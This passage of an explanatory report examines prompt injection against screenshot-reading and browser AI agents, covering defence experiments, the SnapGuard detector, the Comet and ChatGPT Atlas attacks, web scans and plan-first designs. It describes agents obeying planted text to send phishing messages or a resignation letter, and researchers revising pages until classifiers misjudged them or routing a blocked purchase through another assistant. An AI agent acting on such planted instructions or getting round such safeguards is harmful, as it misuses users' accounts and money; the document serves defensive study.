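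Keeping the document as an image isn't a reliable defence, though. When page images contained instructions to replace the answer with a fixed phrase, the same model followed 78% of them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite almost never followed these, but it followed about half of the instructions to add a marker or change the format.

### Detected text that stays in the picture

Finding an instruction in a screenshot doesn't remove it. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen and colleagues tested several simple defences against images from their adaptive attack. One defence had GPT-5-mini transcribe the image, check the transcript for injections and leave out any it found. The agent's model then received the cleaned transcript along with the original image, which still contained the instruction.

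The table gives the percentage of 100 cases in which the model made the attacker's exact tool call:

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| Instruction to treat text in images as data | 36 | 11 | 14 |
| Instruction to use tools only at the user's explicit request | 46 | 8 | 18 |
| Heavy image compression | 21 | 24 | 65 |
| Halving the resolution, then enlarging again | 4 | 25 | 57 |
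| Transcript with detected injections removed | 38 | 19 | 46 |
| The same, with a warning about the image | 32 | 3 | 16 |
| Full transcript, labelled as untrusted | 21 | 6 | 5 |

The transcript with its injections removed helped less than the full transcript on all three models, probably because the full transcript included the planted sentence with a label saying not to follow it, while the cleaned one didn't mention it. A transcript made things much worse on Qwen3-VL-8B, but there it replaced an image that the model was mostly ignoring, while here it accompanied an image that already worked as an attack. The models also differ greatly in size and training.

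No defence worked well on all three models. Blurring the image nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.5 but left more than half of it intact on Gemini, while the instruction about tools did almost nothing to protect GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to any of these defences, so an attacker who revised the images to get past them would probably do better. They also report only attack success for these tests, not how often the models still answered the user's question correctly, which is a particular concern with blurred documents.

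Even if a detector locates the planted text, hiding the corresponding vision tokens from the rest of the model fails to block the instruction. In an experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B, Liu, Xu and colleagues prevented every other position from attending to the positions that held the instruction. This cut the success rate of formatting instructions from 83% to zero when the document was text, but only from 79% to 76% when it was an image. Blocking the whole page cut the image rate to zero.

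The vision encoder had already spread the instruction across the page's other tokens. Keeping the block in place and replacing the features outside the region with those from a clean copy of the page also eliminated the attack, which confirmed this. So neighbouring squares hold traces of a stranger's message, as expected from the structural argument, and those traces can be enough to carry the whole instruction. The program has to paint over the pixels before the encoder processes them, and it can do that only if the detector has found the right place.

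### Attacks without wording

Some attacks contain no explicit instruction for a classifier to recognise, including 390 of the 991 pieces of text in WAInjectBench. Some of the 390 were misleading captions that a captioning model had written for altered product pictures. Others were form fields that collected personal details, and a request for a name or address looks the same on a legitimate form. The five text detectors together caught 8% of these captions and none of the form fields.

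Image detectors also struggle with pictures that an algorithm has optimised, like the rectangles in the MIRAGE experiments. GPT-4o caught none of the benchmark's 500 screenshots with optimised pixels, and all five image detectors together caught 13%. Like MIRAGE, these attacks require access to the target model's internals, which limits the practical damage for now.

An attacker can also make planted text harder to detect by rephrasing it. Liu, Wang and colleagues rewrote the planted posts by hand to keep their purpose without giving an order, and did not optimise the new wording against the detector. The GPT-4o text detector's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%. Their main results give 61% for the original posts, so the starting figure is uncertain, but the drop is large either way.

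Training a detector on more attacks mainly helps it catch those attacks. A small text classifier trained on half of the planted posts caught 90% of the other half but nothing from any other attack. Some image classifiers did catch attacks they weren't trained on, but they also flagged up to 20% of harmless screenshots.

### A detector built for screenshots

Du and colleagues designed SnapGuard, published in April 2026, to deal with these problems using little compute. It runs outside the agent before each action, receives only the raw screenshot, and uses two kinds of evidence.

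One is a measure of how varied the picture is. For each pixel, the program calculates *g*, how sharply the brightness changes at that point, and then takes the variance of *g* over the whole screenshot:

```
score = mean(g²) − (mean(g))²
```

An ordinary page mixes text, pictures and empty space, so it scores high. Du and colleagues observed that malicious screenshots tend to be smoother, with a few hard edges. In their examples, two harmless images each scored about 17,000, and two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672. They set the cut-off so that this measure alone would flag at most 5% of harmless images.

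The other kind of evidence is text, which the program extracts by running ordinary OCR twice, once on the screenshot and once on a copy with the near-white areas inverted to bring out faint writing. It merges the results and searches them for four kinds of phrase: prompts to click something, requests for credentials, invitations to follow a link and attempts to override the agent's instructions. Without the second reading, detection fell from 66% to 57%, which is further evidence that an extractor and a model can read different text in the same picture.

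The test set came from WAInjectBench, with 948 harmless images and 2,185 malicious ones from eight versions of the attacks. SnapGuard had the highest F1 score, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms:

```
F1 = 2 × attacks caught / (2 × attacks caught + false alarms + attacks missed)
```

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms, average | F1 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
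| SnapGuard | 66% | 9% | 0.75 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4o given the image | 55% | 0% | 0.71 | 14.50 |
| Image classifier | 44% | 25% | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o given OCR text | 29% | 0% | 0.45 | 1.31, plus 79 for OCR |

SnapGuard's advantage over GPT-4o comes from attacks that don't use words. It caught 53% of the screenshots with optimised pixels and 75% of the altered product pictures, while GPT-4o caught 0% and 4%. On pop-ups, planted posts and VPI-Bench, GPT-4o was better by 7 to 21 percentage points. SnapGuard's average false-alarm rate combines a 4% rate on single pictures taken from pages with a 14% rate on full screenshots, which are what an agent uses.

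Its clearest strength is speed. It needs no graphics processor and takes 1.81 seconds per screenshot, nearly all of it for OCR. Over 50 screenshots, that adds a minute and a half to a task, compared with 12 minutes for GPT-4o.

Du and colleagues tested robustness by adding random noise to the screenshots, which did no harm, and by swapping the text extractor. Most extractors gave similar results, but one vision-language model that read text poorly cut F1 to 0.46. They left attacks by someone who knows how SnapGuard works to future work. This is a serious gap because the method relies on one smoothness score and a list of phrases. Like escaping in SQL, the list can miss attacks its designers did not anticipate.

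### The same sentence with different tasks and authors

Even a detector that reads all the text in a screenshot can't always tell whether an agent should act on it. A user may have a reminder on her screen to send last year's tax return to her accountant, and a stranger may send her an email containing the same sentence. If she asked the agent to work through her list, it could reasonably act on the reminder, but it should never act on the email. SnapGuard receives neither the user's request nor a record of who wrote what, so it can't distinguish the two cases by the words alone. The detectors in WAInjectBench also judge each piece of text or each image by itself.

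Chang and colleagues also describe a "turn right" sign for a car park unrelated to the journey, alongside the helpful sign at a roadblock and the hostile one at a cliff. Following the car park sign would be a mistake, but the sign isn't an attack, and a detector that treated it as one would raise false alarms on ordinary streets.

Liu, Xu and colleagues showed experimentally that the right response to the same picture can change. They kept the document fixed while the trusted user either prohibited or permitted the action requested in it, without restating that action. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite always carried out the instruction in the page image when the user permitted it and seldom did when the user prohibited it. Qwen3-VL-8B also followed many more of the instructions when permitted, while GPT-5-nano improved much less with images than with text. So at least some models can use the user's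 request to decide whether to follow text in a picture.

A detector that receives only the page must give the same verdict whatever the user asked the agent to do. If half the tenants who open a landlord's email want the agent to follow its steps and half only want a summary, a verdict of "dangerous" is wrong for the first half and a verdict of "safe" leaves the second half unprotected. More training data can't change that, because the screenshot doesn't show what the user wants.

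The developer should give the detector the user's request. The detector then has much the same job as the agent, which is to decide whether a piece of text belongs to the task, and a forged notice about new bank details would be equally hard for both to recognize. A separate detector still helps if it makes different mistakes from the agent. But if it is a language model, it also reads the attacker's words, so the attacker can try to persuade it.

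Detection rates can also overstate the protection a detector gives. In the experiments by Liu, Xu and colleagues, some page images contained instructions to add a marker or change the format. GPT-5-nano identified more than half of these instructions and carried out none of them. A detector that caught every one would have scored 100% without preventing any successful attacks. A fair test would count how many attacks succeed with the detector in place and how many tasks the agent still finishes.

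### False alarms over a whole task

An agent takes many screenshots during a task, and a false alarm on any of them interrupts the user. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless screenshots and its errors are independent, it interrupts about 39% of harmless tasks that take 50 screenshots (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Liu, Wang and colleagues make the same kind of estimate for a single web page. Their combined text detector wrongly flagged 2.5% of comments and issue reports. With an average of 6.7 such texts per page, it would flag about 15.5% of harmless pages.

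GPT-4o wrongly flagged 0.28% of screenshots in WAInjectBench, a rate that would interrupt about 13% of 50-step tasks. SnapGuard's rate of 14% would interrupt nearly all of them.

Errors on successive screenshots are not independent, because most of the screen stays the same from one step to the next. In the extreme case, a detector gives the same result on all 50 screenshots of a task, so a 1% false-alarm rate interrupts only 1% of tasks, but at every step. If the screenshots instead fall into ten groups of five near-identical ones, about 10% of tasks are interrupted. The average is 0.5 false alarms per task in both cases, but correlation concentrates them on particular tasks and particular people. Someone whose mail program happens to trigger the detector could face an alarm in nearly every task and would have good reason to switch the detector off.

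If errors are independent, a detector would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 1,000 screenshots to interrupt fewer than 5% of tasks. Current test sets are too small to confirm a rate that low. A detector that flagged none of the 722 harmless screenshots in WAInjectBench could still have a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%, which would interrupt up to 19% of tasks.

Most alarms would also be false in ordinary use, because real attacks are much rarer than in these tests, where about 70% of the images are malicious. If one screenshot in 1,000 contained an attack, only about one SnapGuard alarm in 210 would be genuine at the rates Du and colleagues measured. After so many false alarms, a user may well dismiss the real one too.

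Correlated errors also make the detector less effective against real attacks. If it catches 66% of attacks and a planted message stays on screen for three steps, independent errors would give it a 96% chance of catching the message at least once. But it checks nearly the same picture each time, so the real chance is probably much closer to 66%. Even if it catches the message at a later step, the agent may have already acted on it at the first.

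## What deployed products show

Deployed agents combine a trained model with detectors and ordinary code that blocks some actions. An attack on a product tests all of these together, on an agent that has access to a real person's accounts. The evidence is selective, though, because security companies choose which attacks to publish and developers choose which of their own tests to publish. Scans of the web count planted instructions but don't show whether any agent obeyed them.

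### Faint text in Comet screenshots

Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, has a built-in assistant that can act on web pages for its user and answer questions about screenshots of them. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib described an attack through the screenshot feature in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. They put instructions on a web page in text too faint for a person to notice. When the user took a screenshot, the assistant treated the text as commands, which directed it to misuse its browser tools.

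Comet captured the instructions in a screenshot, but the model may have received them as text. Chaikin and Sahib suspect that Comet ran OCR on the screenshot and passed the extracted words to the model without separating them from the user's question. They couldn't check, because Comet's code isn't public. If they are right, Comet has the same flaw as a program that pastes a customer's name into an SQL query, and the methods for marking text could fix part of it. Those methods would not apply if the model read the image directly. Whether the model receives text or an image could also affect how often the attack works, since a small model tested by Liu, Xu and colleagues followed some planted instructions far more often in an OCR transcript than in page images.

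The Comet case also differs from a screenshot agent's loop because the user took the screenshot and attached it to a question. The model therefore had more reason to treat the screenshot as part of what the user wanted.

The assistant acted through the user's logged-in accounts. Chaikin and Sahib write that an instruction on an unrelated page could reach banks, healthcare providers, company systems, email and cloud storage. They reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October and published it on 21 October, and they list no reply from the company in their timeline. They don't say how many times they tried the attack or how often it worked.

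Attackers could get into Comet using only text. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier Brave report from August 2025, in which a user asked Comet to summarise a page and the browser passed part of the page's text straight to the model. Chaikin and Sahib found a similar problem in another browser, Fellou, which sent a page's visible text to its model as soon as the user asked it to visit the page. They attribute all these cases to programs that build a prompt without a clear boundary between the user's words and the page's. Some products therefore did not use even the marking available for text.

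Both researchers work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. Chaikin and Sahib mention in an earlier post, *Agentic Browser Security*, that Brave is developing its own assistant that browses for the user. Brave benefits when people worry about its rivals, but those rivals can easily check a demonstration of this kind.

### A planted comment and a WhatsApp account

In August 2026, the security company Zenity presented attacks on five browser agents at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. Zenity lists Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that planted content reached Claude in Chrome by email, Comet through a calendar invitation and Atlas through a social media post.

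Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* examines Atlas, which the lab's researchers consider the most hardened agent browser they have tested. Atlas can't reach the user's files, several classifiers check the pages it visits, and it is supposed to ask before taking sensitive actions.

The researchers posted a comment under a popular post on X. In their demonstration, a user asks Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in that thread. The comment sends Atlas to the attackers' website, which presents further steps as part of signing up. Atlas then opens WhatsApp Web, where the user is logged in, reads the contact list and sends a phishing message to every contact from the user's account. The user does nothing after making the request.

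Planted text that looks like a step in the user's task succeeded much more often than unrelated requests in the VPI-Bench tests on email. Zenity Labs uses the term "intent collision" for cases where the agent merges the user's request and the attacker's into one plan. OpenAI advises users to avoid broad requests, such as telling an agent to take whatever action their email needs, because these make it easier for planted text to steer the agent. However, an attack also worked when the user made a narrow request to sign up for a newsletter.

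Atlas had four defences against the attack: a classifier for suspicious pages, another for prompt injection, a third that judged whether the user really meant to act on a sensitive site, and a rule in the agent's system prompt that it must ask before sending a message. All four depended on a model's judgement, and the researchers got past them by revising their pages until the models misjudged them. Atlas sent the messages even though it had recognised WhatsApp as a sensitive site and its status ribbon was still red.

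The second attack met a firmer limit. Atlas put goods in the user's Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attackers' own, but it would not press the final purchase button. After trying for a couple of days to make it do so, the researchers concluded that the limit was written in ordinary code. They then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did, acting as a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. The limit covered only the purchase button, so it did not stop Atlas from spending the user's money through Rufus.

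It isn't clear whether Atlas read the instructions as pixels or as page text. The researchers noticed that the agent was far more likely to carry on with a small laptop screen than with a large desktop one. After further tests, they concluded that Atlas takes a snapshot of what is on the screen, judges it, scrolls down and judges again. But in browser automation, a snapshot can be a picture or a text outline of the visible page, and screen size would affect both. The attack is good evidence that a well-defended product can confuse a page's words with its user's, but it isn't evidence that pixels made this easier.

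Zenity Labs reported both attacks to OpenAI on 11 January 2026. On 17 February, OpenAI acknowledged "meaningful risks" from prompt injection in agents and called resistance to it an active area of work. The researchers say there is no patch because the agent's job is to read content and act on it, and no single line of code is at fault. SecurityWeek reported in August that the findings Zenity had sent to Anthropic and OpenAI remained unpatched.

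"Unpatched" is hard to interpret for a product whose model changes often. The researchers give no count of attempts and don't report running the attacks again on later versions of Atlas. They also have an interest in the result, since Zenity sells security for AI agents and announced $125 million in new funding during the same conference. The videos and the detailed account make it very likely that the attacks worked, but they don't show how often, or how much effort a less skilled attacker would need.

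### OpenAI's attacker against its own browser

Developers can test their agents in ways that outsiders can't, because outsiders never get to read the agent's reasoning. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a language model that the company trained by reinforcement learning to attack the Atlas agent. The attacking model drafts a planted instruction and sends it to a simulator, which works out how the agent would respond and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses this to improve the draft, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version.

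In OpenAI's example, the attacker puts a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email, follows its instructions, and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply. OpenAI says that its attacker can steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that the attacker found strategies that appeared in neither the company's human testing nor outside reports. The company trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

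OpenAI's account is strong evidence that the earlier version was vulnerable, since the company is describing a failure of its own product. It is much weaker evidence about how safe the new version is, because OpenAI gives no attack success rate from before or after the training and doesn't separate the model's own resistance from the effect of the filters and monitoring around it.

Both omissions matter. A rate measured with every safeguard switched on applies to the product as people use it, while a rate measured without them applies once an attacker has got past the filters, as Zenity's researchers did. The number of attempts matters at least as much. Even a 1% chance per attempt would give an attacker with 100 independent attempts a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, and repeated revision accounted for most of the successful tool-call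 attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

OpenAI's in-house attacker is probably harder to defend against than most criminals, because it has privileged access and a great deal of computing power. But OpenAI trains its agent against the attacks this attacker finds. If the same attacker then had a low success rate, that would partly be because the agent had learned to resist its particular methods, much as some detectors caught only the kind of attack they had trained on. Attacks by people who had no part in the training are a better test, and developers have less control over whether those results are published.

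Zenity's report reached OpenAI 20 days after this post, but Zenity doesn't say when it ran its tests. The tests may have used the older version, so the report doesn't show that the update failed.

OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and social engineering, calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and says that its nature makes deterministic guarantees difficult. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre had reached the same view earlier in December, and Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, agrees in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. Agreement from companies that sell agents is more convincing because they would benefit commercially from claiming the opposite.

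OpenAI's statement covers planted text of every kind, and its example arrives by email. OpenAI is therefore admitting that nothing inside the model enforces the separation of instructions from data, whether the agent reads pixels or text. The statement would still be true if attacks became very rare, and people might use agents despite the remaining risk, as most people use banks despite fraud.

### Scans of the open web

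Attackers may already be leaving instructions for agents on public websites. In April 2026, Google described a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages each month. Google first searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, and most of the matches were articles about prompt injection. It then used its Gemini model to judge whether each match seemed out of place on its page, and people checked what remained.

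Many of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI summaries, or efforts to keep AI systems away from a site. A small number were attempts to steal data or delete files. Google's researchers considered these attempts crude. Most seemed to come from individual site owners experimenting, and the researchers saw little sign of the stronger techniques security specialists had published in 2025.

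Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. A search for known phrases would miss attackers who avoid them and would include people who copied them as a joke.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, written for the security company Forcepoint, reported ten live examples in the same week. One tried to make an agent send $5,000, and others aimed at credentials, donations or the deletion of files. Four were in comments in the page's code, four were hidden by page styling, one was in metadata and one was visible to visitors. Sewani takes them as proof that attackers are actively using the technique, but he documents the planted text, not any agent obeying it. At least two of the ten were meant mainly to produce silly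 output, which fits Google's more cautious reading.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) made the most careful count, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases, added results from two services that scan internet-connected servers, and checked the matches partly by hand. They confirmed 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages. Nearly 8,900 were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce garbage, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets. Thousands were defensive, such as instructions not to reuse personal information or tests to expose automated visitors.

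Khodayari and colleagues also loaded the pages that they could in a browser to find out what a visitor would see. Their counts suggest how much of this text would reach an agent that reads only screenshots:

| Where the instruction was | Number | In a screenshot? |
|---|---|---|
| Server headers, code comments, metadata and similar places | 10,779 | No |
| Page elements that were hidden or obscured | 2,703 | Mostly not, though a model may read faint text |
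| Page elements that a visitor could see | 236 | Yes |
| Gone when the team checked in January 2026 | 1,583 | Unknown |
| Page unreachable | 86 | Unknown |

A screenshot agent would never receive at least 70% of these instructions. In late 2025, reading pixels therefore gave some protection against text planted on the web, because the people planting it were mostly targeting programs that read a page's code. That protection is fragile, because they can reach screenshot agents by making the text visible, even if only faintly, as in the Comet attack.

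None of the three searches reported an instruction drawn inside a picture, and none could have, because all three matched phrases in text and didn't examine the pixels of images. Khodayari and colleagues did find an instruction in an image tag, but that is the code that places a picture on the page. They acknowledge that their search didn't examine pixels and warn that their count may understate the risk to agents that work from screenshots. Running OCR on a sample of pictures would give a first estimate of how common such instructions are, although it would still miss pictures that influence a model without containing words.

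The archive also leaves out most social media, including X, where Zenity planted its comment, and contains no private email. A hostile site could show its instructions only to agents and give the archive's crawler an ordinary page.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 different instructions by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, giving each model the page in four forms. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on the page's code, 1.1% on a text outline of the rendered page, and 0.2% on the server's complete response. The low rates for the longer forms are partly misleading, because models gave no usable answer in 20.3% of runs on the page's code and 25.8% on the complete response. In six cases, a model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway. The models received no images of the pages and could only write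 summaries.

### Attacks on ordinary users

Combining these figures does not give a reliable estimate of the risk. The Common Crawl part of the study found planted instructions on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about one in 124,000. An agent that opened pages at random and followed 3.9% of the instructions it met would obey one about every three million pages. But agents don't open pages at random, and attackers can choose where to put their instructions. Zenity put its comment under a popular post so that many people's agents would come across it, and anyone can send an email to a chosen person. Most of the instructions in the 3.9% were also harmless, and an agent that can click and type may behave differently from a model writing a summary.

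Lists of incidents don't supply the missing number either. The OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, is based on news coverage of Zenity's findings and was partly written by an AI system. It treats the WhatsApp messages as harm to users while also calling the attack a proof of concept. A count of such entries would therefore include researchers' demonstrations as if they were criminal attacks.

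None of these reports identifies an ordinary user who lost money or data because an agent obeyed planted text, but this does not show that no one has. Such a loss would be hard to recognise because the agent acts from the victim's own account. A victim might blame a stolen password or a mistake by the agent, and never find the comment or email that caused the loss.

Developers can best measure how often these attacks succeed, because they can know how many tasks their agents run and what the agents did. OpenAI says it looks for attacks in worldwide use of its products and trains on the techniques it finds, but it doesn't say how many attacks it has found or how many succeeded. Even those counts would include only the attacks that its monitoring noticed. Having people review a random sample of completed tasks would give a better estimate, but they would have to read the private email and purchases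 of users who had agreed to it.

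## Designs that limit what on-screen text can cause

Even if nobody can guarantee that a model will treat a stranger's words as data, developers can limit what those words can cause. David C advises developers to put more effort into ordinary code that constrains a system's actions than into keeping malicious text away from the model. For a screenshot agent, that can mean fixing its steps before it reads anything an outsider wrote, or giving it less of the user's authority. Both approaches work even if the model can't tell whose words it is reading, but they make the agent less useful.

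### Planning before reading

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a design for agents that act through text tools, such as tools that send email or fetch a calendar. A planning model receives the user's request and writes the whole task as a short program before any part of the system reads outside content. A second language model, the reading model, answers questions about emails and documents but can't call tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan line by line. If an email tells the system to forward a file, the interpreter doesn't forward it, because the plan has no line that does so.

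According to Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), CaMeL can also tag each value with its source and with the people allowed to receive it. Code checks these tags before a tool runs, so the system can refuse to email a confidential document to an address that the reading model took from a stranger's message. The main limitation, according to *From Models to Services* (2026), is that the system can't express a task whose steps depend on untrusted content.

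The plan fully protects control flow, meaning which steps run, in what order and under what conditions. It offers much less protection for data flow, meaning the values those steps use. The tags help protect those values only if someone has written a suitable rule for the tool being used.

### A plan for a screen nobody has looked at

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to screenshot agents. This is harder than applying it to agents that call tools, because an email tool always does the same thing, while a click can log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer. A screenshot agent normally reads the screen before each action, but a planner that never sees the screen has to prepare for every state it might be in.

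In one design, a planner writes a long plan, with loops and branches, from the user's request alone. The plan can call a reading model, which receives a screenshot or the page's text and returns a description, the position of an element, or whether something is true. An interpreter stores these answers and uses them to run the finished plan, and the planner never receives them.

Suppose the user wants this month's weather forecast for Manchester. The plan first calls the reading model to describe the screen. A second call compares the description with a prediction, such as "a weather website is open", and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. The interpreter then takes the branch that the planner wrote for that answer. The plan requests the position of the search box and clicks it only after this check. If the reading model can't find the box, the plan tries other descriptions of it. After each click,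 the program checks whether the screen has changed.

The plans for agents that read screenshots averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and about 40 branches. CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents with text tools, averaged 52 lines, five calls and four branches. About half of the steps in a screen plan are fallbacks that don't run on any given attempt, but they still matter. A version with a generic planning prompt solved 11 of 60 tasks within three attempts, while the version that checked its predictions before acting solved 35.

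Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's tags and rules, because a rule about clicks means little without knowing what is being clicked. Instead, they tested checks on the reading model's answers. In one version, another model compares the proposed position with the page's code. A stronger version adds one more model, usually from a different company, that also checks the screenshot. If a check finds signs of an attack, the run stops and the user receives a record of it.

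### How much performance remains

The researchers measured how much the protection reduced task success on OSWorld, the desktop benchmark used in the pop-up experiments. Without protection, and with a limit of 15 actions per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the 339 tasks that a program could score. They then gave those 109 tasks to the protected version, which solved 31 (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five attempts.

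The paper's headline claim that the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance is based on five attempts per task. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that this is an upper bound, since somebody has to recognise the successful attempt. A scoring program does that on a benchmark, but an agent can't pay a bill five times and keep the best result, so 28% is the better guide for such tasks.

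Even that figure may make the protected version of Claude look somewhat worse than it is, because unprotected Claude probably wouldn't solve all 109 tasks again on a second run, and the researchers didn't give the protected version the tasks that unprotected Claude had failed.

They also report that the design improved a small open model, UI-TARS, by up to 19%. Its score rose from 24.4% to 29.0% of all 369 tasks. Both scores include 30 tasks that no program could score, which were counted as successes. But the protected version had three attempts and the unprotected version had one. On first attempts alone, the protected version solved 51 of the 339 scorable tasks, and the unprotected version solved 60.

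Planner quality made the most difference. Three quite different reading models solved between 65% and 68% of the same 60 tasks within five attempts, while nine planners solved between 4 and 12 of 17 tasks. The best planner was GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, so the gap may be smaller today. The protected agent processed 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected one, and 6.6 times as many with both checks on.

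### Steering the agent into a wrong branch

The reading model can still return a false answer, and the interpreter will act on it. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call "branch steering", the attacker uses this to make the agent take the wrong path among those the planner wrote, without adding a step to the plan.

In a simple example, an attacker disguises an advertisement as a cookie notice. Plans for browser tasks nearly always include a step to find and accept the cookie notice. The model that reads the screen returns the advertisement's position, the agent clicks there, and the browser opens the attacker's site. The attack works without giving the model any instructions.

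The checks caught only some of these attacks. In a common type of advertisement, the advertiser supplies only a picture and a link, and the page's code labels the area as an advertisement. The code check flagged attacks using this type in six of ten runs. Other advertisements carry their own code, which lets the attacker replace that label. The stronger check flagged these attacks in five of ten runs. Each check also wrongly stopped three of eight harmless browser tasks within five attempts, nearly always because it misclassified a real cookie notice as fake.

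The second attack used a banner with pixels adjusted by an algorithm. On a website about medicines, the plan called for the link to a list of natural products, but the reading model returned the position of a particular drug's link and gave a plausible reason. The link and the page were both genuine, so both checks passed. The team made the banner for UI-TARS, and such images have mostly failed on commercial models they weren't made for, so the cookie notice is the more practical threat for now.

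Foerster and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the user's task and can roughly predict the plan. That is realistic for cookie notices, which come up in almost every browser task, but less so for steps particular to one user. They rank attacks accordingly. Sending the agent to the wrong site or making it fail takes only one false answer. Stealing money requires a signed-in agent and a plan that already includes a payment, and they estimate that it also takes at least two false answers that fit together. An attack cannot add a new step to the plan.

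### Paying the electricity bill

For the electricity bill, a much simplified plan might look like this:

```
open the mail program
bill = FIND the latest message from the electricity company
click bill
amount  = READ the amount due
account = READ the account to pay
open the bank's website
if CHECK that the user is signed in:
    enter account and amount
    click FIND the "Pay" button
else:
    stop and tell the user
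```

The words in capitals are calls to the reading model. The planner wrote everything else before the system opened the inbox.

Suppose the stranger's message asks the agent to forward last year's tax return. Even if the message influences the reading model, that model can only answer the question in the plan with a position, an amount, an account number or a yes or no. No line in the plan forwards anything, so the attack fails however many times it is tried. No marking scheme, training method or detector for language models has offered that guarantee.

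The stranger can do better by sending a message that looks like a bill. If he uses the electricity company's name as his sender name, the reading model may return the position of his message as "the latest message from the electricity company". The plan then reads the stranger's account number from it, types the number into the bank's website and clicks the genuine "Pay" button. The user wanted each of these steps, and one false answer is enough for the attack to work, so the estimate of two looks too optimistic for this task.

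A false amount is less useful to the stranger if the account is correct, because the extra money goes to the electricity company. He could still cause trouble with a false amount, or stop the task with a message that leads the reading model to report that the user isn't signed in.

A reading model that must return an account number instead of free text can't pass along a persuasive sentence, but it can still return the wrong account. Seip and colleagues point out that even a yes or no can send an agent down a harmful branch, so their system checks the value itself. In their example, a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends one called termcolor. A component that never sees the recommendation works out what the answer should be from trusted sources, and ordinary code compares the two. Someone posting on the forum can make the check fail but can't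 make a package of their choosing pass.

An agent paying a bill can check the account number against a trusted source, the list of payees the user has already saved at the bank, and should stop the payment if the number isn't there. The amount is harder to check because it changes every month. The agent could look it up on the company's own website or accept only amounts close to last month's payment, which would limit the error without ruling it out.

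### Separate and logged-out sessions

The other approach leaves the agent free to choose its steps but takes away some of its authority. David C cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an agent that has read a stranger's email can do only what the stranger could do, so it can't use the user's bank account.

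The simplest design is a browser session with no accounts signed in. Planted text can still mislead the agent, but can't make it send messages or spend money as the user. Zenity's phishing messages went out through WhatsApp because the user was signed in there.

A logged-out agent can't pay the electricity bill either. The user could split the task between two sessions, one that reads the inbox and one that signs in to the bank and never opens the inbox. Only an amount and an account number would pass between them. This blocks the tax return attack, but the account number could still belong to the false payee. The user also has to set up the sessions and sign in to each account when it is needed.

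A separate browser is not enough by itself. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's agent mode worked in a remote browser, but they found no way to approve or deny its actions there, and it opened Gmail without asking. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, kept its permission to use a folder whenever the user reopened an old session. As far as they could tell, the user could withdraw that permission only through the operating system or by uninstalling the app.

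### Site lists

A site list names the websites an agent may visit. In the design by Seip and colleagues, the user lists trusted sites and email contacts once, and the agent can follow links only to those sites. This stops the fake cookie notice from taking the agent to the attacker's page. It would also have kept Atlas away from the website that Zenity's planted comment directed it to, unless the user had allowed every site.

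Restricting an agent to a list of approved sites does not protect against text planted on those sites. For example, an agent that pays a bill received by email needs access to the user's mail site, where a stranger's email can contain planted instructions. It also needs access to the bank's site, where it can send a payment to the wrong account without visiting any unlisted site.

A finer filter can control what the agent does on each site. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes ceLLMate, a system that checks the requests a browser sends to a website instead of checking clicks. A click on "Send" and a click on "Next page" may look alike to a program that receives only coordinates, but they produce different network requests, so a rule could let an agent read email but not send it. Foerster and colleagues think this would be hard to extend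 to whole-computer agents, because desktop programs have no common protocol to filter.

Restricting an agent to a list of approved sites works worst for tasks where the user doesn't know the right sites in advance, such as finding a plumber. A short list makes these tasks impossible, and a long one gives attackers more pages to write on.

### Spending caps

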